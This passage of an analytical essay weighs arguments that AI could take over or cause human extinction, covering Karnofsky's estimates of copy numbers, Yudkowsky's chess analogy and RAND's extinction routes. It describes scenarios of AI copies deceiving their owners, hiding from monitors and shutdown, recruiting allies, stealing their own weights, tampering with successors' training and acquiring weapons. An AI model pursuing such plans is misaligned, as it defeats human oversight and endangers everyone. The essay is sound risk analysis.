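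OpenAI's hardware for running models could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day. Divided among 7 million workers, that is about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second each, a sixth of what Karnofsky allowed. So his figure looks cautious, if anything, at least for tasks that GPT-5 could do. If a worker instead needs $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, the same machines could run only about 100,000 workers.

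Earlier guesses fell in the same wide range. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million copies of GPT-6 to run in parallel.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world could run. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 through 2027, then used the projection to work out how many chips manufacturers could make and how many agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro,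 the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats as an upper bound.

The copies' speed matters as well as their number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years, projects that a leading company will be running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million running at human speed, and they would finish a long chain of reasoning far sooner.

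| Estimate | Hardware | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | One developer's, after a training run of $10^{30}$ operations | About 300 million copy-years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | About 7 million full-time workers |
| Li and Bye, top models | World chip production, 2025–2027 | 33–167 million agents at once |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | The same | About 1.9 billion agents at once |
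| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | About 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's 7 million AI workers multiplied 4.6-fold a year from October 2025, they would pass 300 million in the spring of 2028. At 2.6-fold a year, they would pass that number in the autumn of 2029.

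The hardware side of Karnofsky's argument has held up well. Running a copy still takes far less computing power than training the model, and computing power has grown faster than he assumed. He also assumed a single system from a single developer, which has turned out to be wrong, although he had called it a simplification.

The counts can't show whether a copy can replace a human worker. Epoch AI cautioned that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, and Li and Bye counted only hours. The first system to match a good human professional at everything might have to think at great length about each problem. If each copy needed 100 times the computing power Karnofsky assumed, his estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 3 million.

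His formula also leaves out memory constraints. A model has to keep its working material in memory, and long projects involve a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of a large open model running on all the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are closer to what agents handle on long jobs. At 35 tokens per second for each session, the chips could run about 570 million of the shorter sessions at once, or 14 million of the longer ones.

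### From copies to power

Three hundred million remote workers would start with no army or territory, but Karnofsky sketched how they might acquire both. In his scenario, the copies earn money and recruit human allies, who help them get property and servers that nobody else can shut down, which he called an "AI headquarters". They then expand, do research, break into computer systems around the world and obtain robots and weapons, until they can overpower everyone else. He gave many variants and said that his concern didn't depend on any one of them, so the argument is partly non-constructive.

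Li and Bye calculated that if a fifth of the computing power in their projection served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, though they warned that demand might not keep up. But that money goes to the companies that own the agents. Copies that have escaped their owner have to sell work that customers can also buy from the developer, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the hardware. Karnofsky also suggested that copies could earn money by trading on financial markets, but a hundred million equally good traders would mostly compete with one another. A rogue population's income would therefore grow much more slowly than its numbers. It could still be enough to get started, since even a small business can rent servers.

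Recruiting allies requires the least new technology. Karnofsky's list of ways to do it included deception, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover. But it is hard to keep the plan secret. If each of 100 people who know the truth has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Allies who think they work for an ordinary company don't pose this risk, but they may quit or call the police when the orders get strange.

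Housing a huge population of AIs at 2025 efficiency would have taken more than the fairly modest amount of property, perhaps underground, that Karnofsky thought sufficient. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers needed the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one chip for every 15 workers. Epoch AI describes a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the equivalent of 700,000 such chips, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. At the same ratios, a headquarters for a million workers would need about 110 megawatts and more than $3 billion, while one for ten thousand would need about one megawatt. The larger headquarters would be hard to hide underground because the power company would notice its demand. It would be much easier to disguise as a normal data centre with human owners, and every gain in efficiency would make it smaller.

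The argument is weakest on equipment, because the calculation doesn't show that the copies would have robots or drones. Karnofsky answered the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could pay or persuade people to act for them and operate machines remotely. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and he thought we should worry about that too.

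The comparison makes the threat easier to take seriously, but people on another planet would have their own factories, whereas the copies start with none. In most versions of the story, the copies get their equipment because humans have already put AI in charge of vehicles, robots and weapons. Karnofsky called this assumption a reasonable default but not strictly necessary. Without it, the copies would have to build or capture an arsenal before anyone stopped them, and having more copies doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting.

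### Switching the servers off

People can shut down copies that run on servers by cutting the power. Most of the servers are also in a few places. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. If the chips that Li and Bye projected are split between countries in the same proportions, a shutdown in both countries would still leave roughly 6 million to 30 million agents using top models, but other governments could shut those down.

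Karnofsky agreed that people could drastically cut the AIs' numbers once the threat was obvious to everyone, but he thought the AIs could keep it from becoming obvious. They might exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work while they planned a takeover, or they might hide among many human-owned sites. Once the AIs had a well-armed headquarters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today, especially if they were unsure how dangerous it was.

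This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the off switch makes takeover impossible. But a lower-bound argument has to show that the copies could feasibly evade the switch, and listing ways they might do it doesn't show that. Throughout the build-up, the copies would have to escape detection by the company's staff, its power meters and any AI systems watching the servers.

Governments might instead limit human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. Karnofsky thought this would leave what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere", because anyone with enough computing power could create a large AI population. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people, and rent more servers with the profits. In this version of the argument, a few copies have to do what millions do in the main version, and they begin as ordinary cybercriminals, whom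 the police already look for. They may also find little idle hardware. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold.

### Warning signs

Another objection is that some AIs would misbehave early and give people time to react. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents but doubted that they would make the world stop using AI. He pointed out that in many civil wars, people who have avoided hopeless attacks start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because governments also put down many revolts, often because someone informed on the rebels.

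He went further in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, saying that in many ways the best strategy for an AI that wants to take over is to do nothing. It would be helpful and honest until people trusted it with almost everything, and there would be no bad behaviour to find.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a patient AI might not last that long, because its developer could replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could create a deadline. An AI facing one might try to tamper with its successors' training, which he thought people should watch for above all. A warning sign can also go unrecognised, because many business customers use AI under agreements to delete all records of their conversations. After a disaster, investigators might be unable to tell whether the AI or its user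 was responsible.

### How many copies have to cooperate

Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, but Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes essay that a balance of power among their systems doesn't help if the AIs are willing to coordinate against us. What matters then is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. His conclusion follows if the AIs are willing to coordinate, but otherwise some of them are on our side and we can infer very little from the total.

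Suppose there are $N$ copies and $H$ people of working age. A share $f$ of the copies joins the takeover, and the rest defend people. The attackers outnumber the defenders only if

$$fN > (1-f)N + H, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H}{2N}$$

Even if all of Karnofsky's 300 million copies joined a takeover, they would not outnumber the 5 billion people, so his argument needs the number of copies to grow into the billions. With 10 billion copies, more than three-quarters would have to join to outnumber the people and the remaining copies combined. The required share never falls below half, however many copies there are.

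Headcount is a crude measure of strength, because a small, united group can beat a large, unprepared one, and copies may think much faster than people. Many of the other AIs might also take neither side. If only a tenth of 50 billion copies defended people and the rest of the loyal ones did nothing, the attackers would need just over a fifth of the copies. So the result depends at least as much on what the other AIs do as on how many copies the hardware can run.

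Copies of one model might cooperate because they start out identical. If one wants to take over, the others may want the same thing, and each can guess how the others will react. But a copy that writes software in one company and a copy that guards the servers in another have different instructions and information. A copy that receives an invitation to revolt can't easily tell whether it comes from an ally or from a researcher running a test. Systems from different developers don't start out identical, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, although Anthropic and OpenAI may come to use more of it.

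Karnofsky said little about how the AIs would coordinate, except to suggest in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Email would let them communicate, but to fight the world's governments they would also need a common plan, up-to-date information about what their opponents were doing, and a way to settle disagreements among millions of participants. Groups of AI agents have already acted together against their developers' wishes, as in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but on a far smaller scale.

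Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. Karnofsky's argument requires 300 million copies to accomplish about as much as 300 million workers, though it doesn't require the group to become superintelligent. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so the ten-thousandth copy assigned to a problem may add very little.

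Karnofsky has since put more weight on coordination. In a 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris), he still held that one can make the whole case for serious concern while assuming that AI never gets smarter than a human. But he also described a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. He doubted that a takeover would kill everyone, since the AIs might give up very little by leaving people alive on Earth.

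In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from coordination, for example between AIs at different companies. He thought we would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if they were far more capable than people. This condition is somewhat weaker than the 2022 premise, because the AIs no longer have to share a goal, but it is still demanding.

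He also hoped that people could make takeover "really hard or basically impossible" while AI is still near human level, the level his 2022 argument was about. By then he worked at Anthropic, a leading AI developer of which his wife is a co-founder and president, so he had a large financial stake in the company. The two positions are compatible because in 2022 he stipulated that the AIs were already united against us, whereas in 2025 he was asking how to keep them from uniting. His hopes rested partly on the same large numbers, since even a few months of work by human-level AIs could supply millions of person-years of research on making their successors safe, provided that people can get honest work out of them.

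## Arguing from superior skill without naming a method

In Karnofsky's argument, the AI copies need money, servers and weapons, and a critic can ask how they would get each of them. Another kind of argument avoids such questions by not specifying how an AI would take over. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky has long argued that humanity would be in the same position against a superintelligence.

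### Predicting the winner without the moves

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same next move for either. The belief still implies a prediction that can fail, namely that a game between them will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

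Yudkowsky compared predicting a skilled agent's success to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport, because the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. Anyone who could predict all of a superhuman program's moves could play just as well by copying them.

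Chess ratings turn this into a number. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. TechSpot puts the program Stockfish nearly 800 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. At 800 points the formula gives 0.99, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from a hundred games. The calculation uses no information about openings or tactics.

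Applied to takeover, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When skill decides a contest, a much more skilled player nearly always wins, even if the loser can't foresee how.
2. A superintelligence would be much more skilled than humanity at getting what it wants.
3. A conflict between a superintelligence and humanity would be a contest that skill decides.
4. So a superintelligence that tried to take over would nearly always succeed, by some route or other.

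If the argument from superior skill works, it proves more than a worked example of takeover would, because it shows that an attempt would probably succeed and not just that takeover is feasible.

People who use the argument often leave out the claim that skill would decide the conflict. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, comes close to stating it when he calls the world "a larger chess board". *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, quotes him and argues that a smarter adversary would be even harder to outmanoeuvre in real life than in chess, because real life offers many more ways to attack.

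We are confident about Kasparov, though, because he has won many chess games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity, so the argument depends on extending that confidence from chess to a different kind of contest. Yudkowsky seems aware of this gap. In his 2025 parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a club player insists that good players just have different strengths, and offers to cover a visiting master's weaknesses. The master declines because one chess player can simply be better than another, but he concedes that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth".

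### What the story of Sable is for

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its chapter on a conflict with a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and draw on science that nobody has discovered yet.

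Three later chapters tell a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the story "isn't a prediction". Each plot choice may be plausible, but the probability of the whole sequence falls quickly as the choices add up. A story with ten steps that each have an 80% chance of happening has about an 11% chance of coming true.

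*Why did you pick this setup?* explains why the authors tell the story anyway. A story ties the abstract arguments together, and some people find the danger more real once they can picture one path to it. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write, and they slowed Sable's rise so readers could follow it. They think ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one, because an outcome is easy to predict when almost every path leads to it. But they rest their case on the general arguments in the first part of the book.

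A named route also gives critics something to attack. Kraus points out that a more cautious developer might have noticed Sable thinking in a language its monitors couldn't read, and that better security might have kept it from stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that Sable had other options, since they never said it would take this route. For the same reason, a reader who finds the case much stronger after reading the story is relying on details that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect to be wrong.

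"We'd Lose" invites sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. It reports that such stories have made the AI either unrealistically easy to align with human wishes or unrealistically powerless. But the dispute is about how much power the AI would have, so the exercise mostly persuades people who already agree with "We'd Lose".

Kraus also thought a world with AI as good as Sable would be less careless than the one described. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and nobody ever suspects an AI of causing the plague.

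### Chess with pieces missing

An AI that turned against humanity would start with far fewer resources than its opponents, so a better comparison than ordinary chess is chess at odds, where the stronger player begins with pieces missing.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence" by estimating from ratings how the chess program AlphaZero would do against a grandmaster if it played without its queen. AlphaZero is rated about 3500, and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should drop to roughly 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably.

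titotal, the physicist who reviewed the diamond research, tried it. As titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, explains, an amateur rated about 1100 has roughly a one-in-1.3-million chance against Stockfish in an even game. With an extra queen, titotal won about nine games in ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. With an extra rook, it took about 50 games to win one.

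Stockfish looks for the best moves, which is not the best way to play when far behind. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that an engine playing at odds does better to create and maintain tension, even if it gives up even more material. Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman program, has versions made for playing at odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on home computers, reported results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

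| Engine | What it gave up | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Queen | titotal, rated about 1100 | Engine lost about 90% |
| Stockfish | Two bishops | titotal | Engine lost about half |
| Stockfish | Rook | titotal | Engine lost about 2% |
| Leela | Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166, slow games | Engine won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Leela | Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714, blitz | Engine won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
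| Leela | Queen, in return for a knight | Masters and grandmasters, blitz | Only one player came out ahead |

In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5 despite starting with an extra rook. Jeffery Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, winning by 20 to 14 after a losing first day. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* cautions that casual online games may overstate the engine's strength, but the Jerusalem players competed for prize money and were supervised to prevent cheating. None of them beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

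So skill made up for far more material than the estimate on paper allowed. Kaufman reckons that a human now needs to be close to international master strength, around 2400, to break even in blitz with an extra queen, whereas the essay rated AlphaZero without its queen at 1500. When Leela's queen-odds version first appeared, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put it at only about 1800 on Lichess's own scale, at a somewhat slower speed. titotal had beaten Stockfish when it played without a queen, but those wins turned out to be a poor guide to how well an engine could play with that handicap.

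People do much better against Leela when they have time to think. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds, Leela performs about 600 rating points worse in slow games than in blitz. He thinks a player rated about 2400 would break even in a slow game with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin narrowly won a slow match with an extra knight. If the comparison with chess carries over to AI takeover, people would fare worst in a crisis that unfolds in minutes and much better in one that takes months.

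An advantage in material is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman values an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for a strong master and perhaps 50 for a typical eight-year-old. The value of humanity's advantage in factories and armies would likewise depend on whether governments could agree on how to use them.

titotal is right that no amount of skill overcomes every handicap. A lone king can't deliver checkmate, so a chess engine with only a king cannot win unless its opponent resigns. Chess players can see how many pieces are missing and look up how such games usually end, but nobody knows how large a handicap an AI would face in a takeover. titotal thinks it could be enormous if people caught the AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers.

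### What chess leaves out

In chess, both players see the whole board. Real life allows secrecy, which titotal lists alongside betrayal and new technology as favouring the more intelligent side. That seems right on balance, but secrecy also helps defenders, because an AI can't be certain which servers someone is watching or whether a security hole is a trap.

A chess engine can also explore millions of positions before it moves, with very little time or computation, whereas much of what an AI would need to know about the physical world comes only from experiments, as the nanotechnology case showed. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so fit about 200 years of thought into a week. It agrees that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because tests take time. If a 20-year research programme consists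 of 18 years of thinking and 2 years of waiting for results, that speed would cut the thinking to about 16 hours, but the waiting would still take 2 years.

MIRI answers that a fast-thinking AI would plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, so that it needed very few, and would favour tiny machines that run experiments quickly. Kraus accepts that such methods could bring very large speed-ups but doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

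Some systems are hard to predict however clever the predictor is. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces. Human affairs may be similarly hard to predict. *Playing in the dark* cites Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, in which even the best forecasters' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted a few years ahead.

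Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan fixed years in advance, but less of one to someone who can watch what happens and respond. A good pinball player can't foresee the twelfth bounce but can still keep the ball in play with the flippers. How much chaos hinders an AI therefore depends largely on how soon it learns that a plan has gone wrong and whether it can still act by then.

A chess game has only two sides, but Kraus notes that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears. As with Karnofsky's copies, the outcome depends heavily on which side these agents take. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out, while Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

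Finally, a chess player who walks away from the board loses, whereas people can decline to build a superintelligence, or build one and keep it offline. MIRI wants them not to build one. It concedes that an AI buried deep underground with no network connection could do no harm, but expects developers to connect their systems because an isolated one would be useless to them. An AI can also delay the conflict by behaving helpfully until it is ready to win. The resources on each side therefore depend heavily on who chooses when the conflict starts.

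### Intelligence and power

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. It argues that these are separate abilities, since Google Maps can predict traffic but can't clear it. If intelligence includes steering by definition, then a superintelligence is powerful by definition, and the argument assumes its conclusion.

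This is a good objection to the premise that a superintelligence would be better than humanity at getting what it wants. Defenders of the premise have to show how better thinking leads to more control. The review's other claim, that language models only predict and cannot act in the world, is outdated because people now routinely use them as agents for long tasks.

Reason also argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would push back against an AI in ways it couldn't calculate. That would make a civilisation very hard to manage, but wrecking one takes much less foresight. The objection is therefore stronger against an AI that has to run a complicated economy than against one that only has to disable its opponents.

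Yudkowsky's main answer to lists of obstacles is that they contain only what people have thought of. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might think of running river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* similarly argues that because most of us are surprised by what a few people with extreme skills can do, we should expect a superintelligence to surprise us more.

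The example supports the claim that unimagined methods exist. But even an eleventh-century householder who understood the sketch would have needed a compressor, a refrigerant and a source of power. An unimagined method may likewise require parts that don't exist yet.

A superintelligence wouldn't have to be good at everything to beat humans. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish misjudges as wins, though Stockfish still beats every human. MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work. This helps the AI a great deal if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. But if they all depend on the AI staying hidden for two years, and the chance of that is 30%, then even a thousand attempts can't raise the overall chance of success above 30%.

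### Evidence that could count against the claim

A critic who refutes one route to takeover will be told that the AI would use another. In a 2023 question-and-answer session, recorded in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky called his view of what happens once AI passes a certain level of capability "a falsifiable hypothesis". He added that if it fails to be falsified, everyone is dead. His view is therefore a claim about the world, but testing it requires building the system, so nobody can use the test to decide whether to build it.

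Refuted routes should make a reader somewhat less confident that a feasible route exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, and a team of experts then looks for it. The experts have a 40% chance of finding a convincing route if one exists, and a 10% chance of mistakenly convincing themselves if none does. Success should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 80%, and failure should lower it to 40%.

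Yudkowsky could say that people would hardly ever find the route a superintelligence would use. If the 40% is really 12%, a failed search lowers the estimate only to about 49%, but a successful search raises it only to about 55%. On those assumptions, a plausible story such as Sable's also adds very little evidence. It is inconsistent to treat finding a good route as strong evidence and failing to find one as no evidence.

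Yudkowsky has accepted evidence against a claim he made about skill. In 2016, while AlphaGo was winning its match against a top Go professional, he wrote that its games looked even to human players until it won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note calling the post at least partially invalidated (Yudkowsky 2016, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*). A single loss could count against his claim because it was about a particular system playing a particular game.

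Researchers could get similar evidence about wider contests by staging them between AI systems and better-resourced opponents, with hidden information, slow experiments and possible allies. If skill decides such contests, better models should win from a greater disadvantage, as Leela did. If models kept improving but the resources needed to hold them off stopped growing, that would count against the argument. The defenders could also list in advance every method they can think of that the AI might use to win. If the argument is right, stronger models will increasingly win by methods missing from the list.

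The strongest evidence against this argument would be a bottleneck that every route to takeover has to pass through. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a competent one, because the game has so few options that people can check them all. Nobody can check every option in the real world, but people may be able to rule out many at once. If any AI capable of takeover needed large data centres for a year, and people could reliably detect the attempt and cut the power in time, they would block even routes that no one has imagined. This safeguard would work only until an AI could do the same work on a few ordinary computers.

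## Testing a route against obstacles: RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Finding a bottleneck requires examining particular routes, and few people have done so in detail. Most warnings about extinction from AI are vague, as Chin observed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), and they rarely explain step by step how today's systems would lead to a catastrophe. In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, one serious attempt to work out how an AI could kill everyone.

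In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, explained that a RAND team set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered. One good scenario would prove it wrong. The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI would make one. They defined extinction as the death of every human being.

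The wording makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A route can be feasible without being "conclusive". Refuting the hypothesis also requires someone to describe a scenario, so the argument from superior skill can't refute it even if that argument is sound. The hypothesis could therefore survive even if AI were extremely dangerous.

### Warheads, diseases and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team supposed that an AI could launch all of them. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic, but Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

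This conclusion doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, because a superintelligence that seized every warhead would still have only about 12,000, though it depends on the size of the stockpile, which an AI in charge of weapons factories could increase, and on models of nuclear winter that nobody has tested at full scale. It also doesn't show that an AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered three ways this might happen: a government gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceives the people who can order a launch, or it takes control of the weapons without permission.

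Disease came closer to an extinction scenario. Vermeer calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to leave only 5,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, so it saw reaching everyone as the main difficulty. Some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would need another way to kill them. If one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 800,000 people would survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected. The team couldn't determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

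The third route was to heat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could retreat as far as the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere for people to live. The heat would also reach the isolated communities that could survive the other two routes.

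The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage quoted by The Sociable, and added that AI's role was unclear. Of the four strengths of "could", they had good grounds for "buildable", since the gases exist and factories can make them in bulk. They hadn't shown that the outcome was feasible for an AI, which would have to organize production on that scale and hide its purpose from international monitors.

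A stockpile of 300 megatons would be hard to hide, because a leak of just 0.01% in a year would release 30,000 tonnes. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere have detected smaller changes. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI could hardly count on nobody looking for the source of a leak, though tracing it can take years, as it did then.

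The RAND team also recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods. If three disasters each spared 1% of the people alive at the time, and survival in each were independent, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would be left. Remote, self-sufficient communities would have better odds in all three, however, so the true number would probably be much higher. But the team pointed out that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

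### What the AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, and concludes that an attempt without all four would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

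The list is a useful start, but probably not every route needs everything on it. The objective is a motive, which the team had set aside, and a human could supply it. Whether the AI has to outlast its maintainers depends on the route. The minimum requirements The Sociable reports from the team for the greenhouse route don't include survival without people, probably because gases that last for centuries keep heating the planet whether or not the AI is still running. The AI might have to stop people from undoing the damage, but that could take much less time.

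The team also drew up the list from three routes. To show that all four items are necessary for extinction in general, they would need an argument about routes they didn't examine.

### Control first, extinction later

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Besides disputing Vermeer's advice against halting AI development, it made two main criticisms.

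One of the Observatory's objections was that RAND considered only three routes to extinction. The RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and they were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. The Observatory is plainly right as a matter of logic, but it offered no fourth method of killing everyone directly, and commenters on the post asked for a concrete example. One reply described what an AI could do to people already under its control, which doesn't address the case where people are still resisting.

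The Observatory also overstated the disagreement by writing that RAND had found all three routes highly unlikely. The RAND team regarded one route as a true extinction threat and couldn't rule out another. Vermeer's article is easy to read this way, though, because it stresses how hard extinction would be.

The other criticism is more serious. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

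RAND's main obstacle was that some people would hide or isolate themselves. That is a serious problem for an AI that has to kill everyone quickly while they resist, but much less of one for an AI that has already disarmed them and has centuries to look. One commenter accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods that could cause extinction directly. But RAND was asking whether AI could cause extinction, and a takeover followed by a slow extinction would still do so.

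The share of the Dutch population killed at Rotterdam is weak evidence of how many deaths it takes to make a country surrender. German bombs killed more than 40,000 British civilians in the Blitz of 1940–41, about seven times as large a share of the population, and Britain fought on. The Dutch surrendered because a German army was already in the country and the bombers could destroy other cities. For a similar threat to work, an AI would need its own forces or people willing to use theirs on its behalf.

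The Netherlands was also free again five years later. Humanity would have no outside allies to liberate it, so the comparison may be too optimistic. Still, one reply in the thread argued that an AI would not need to hurry after humans lost control, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That assumes the control is permanent, which an argument for takeover has to establish.

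### One sound route and many failed ones

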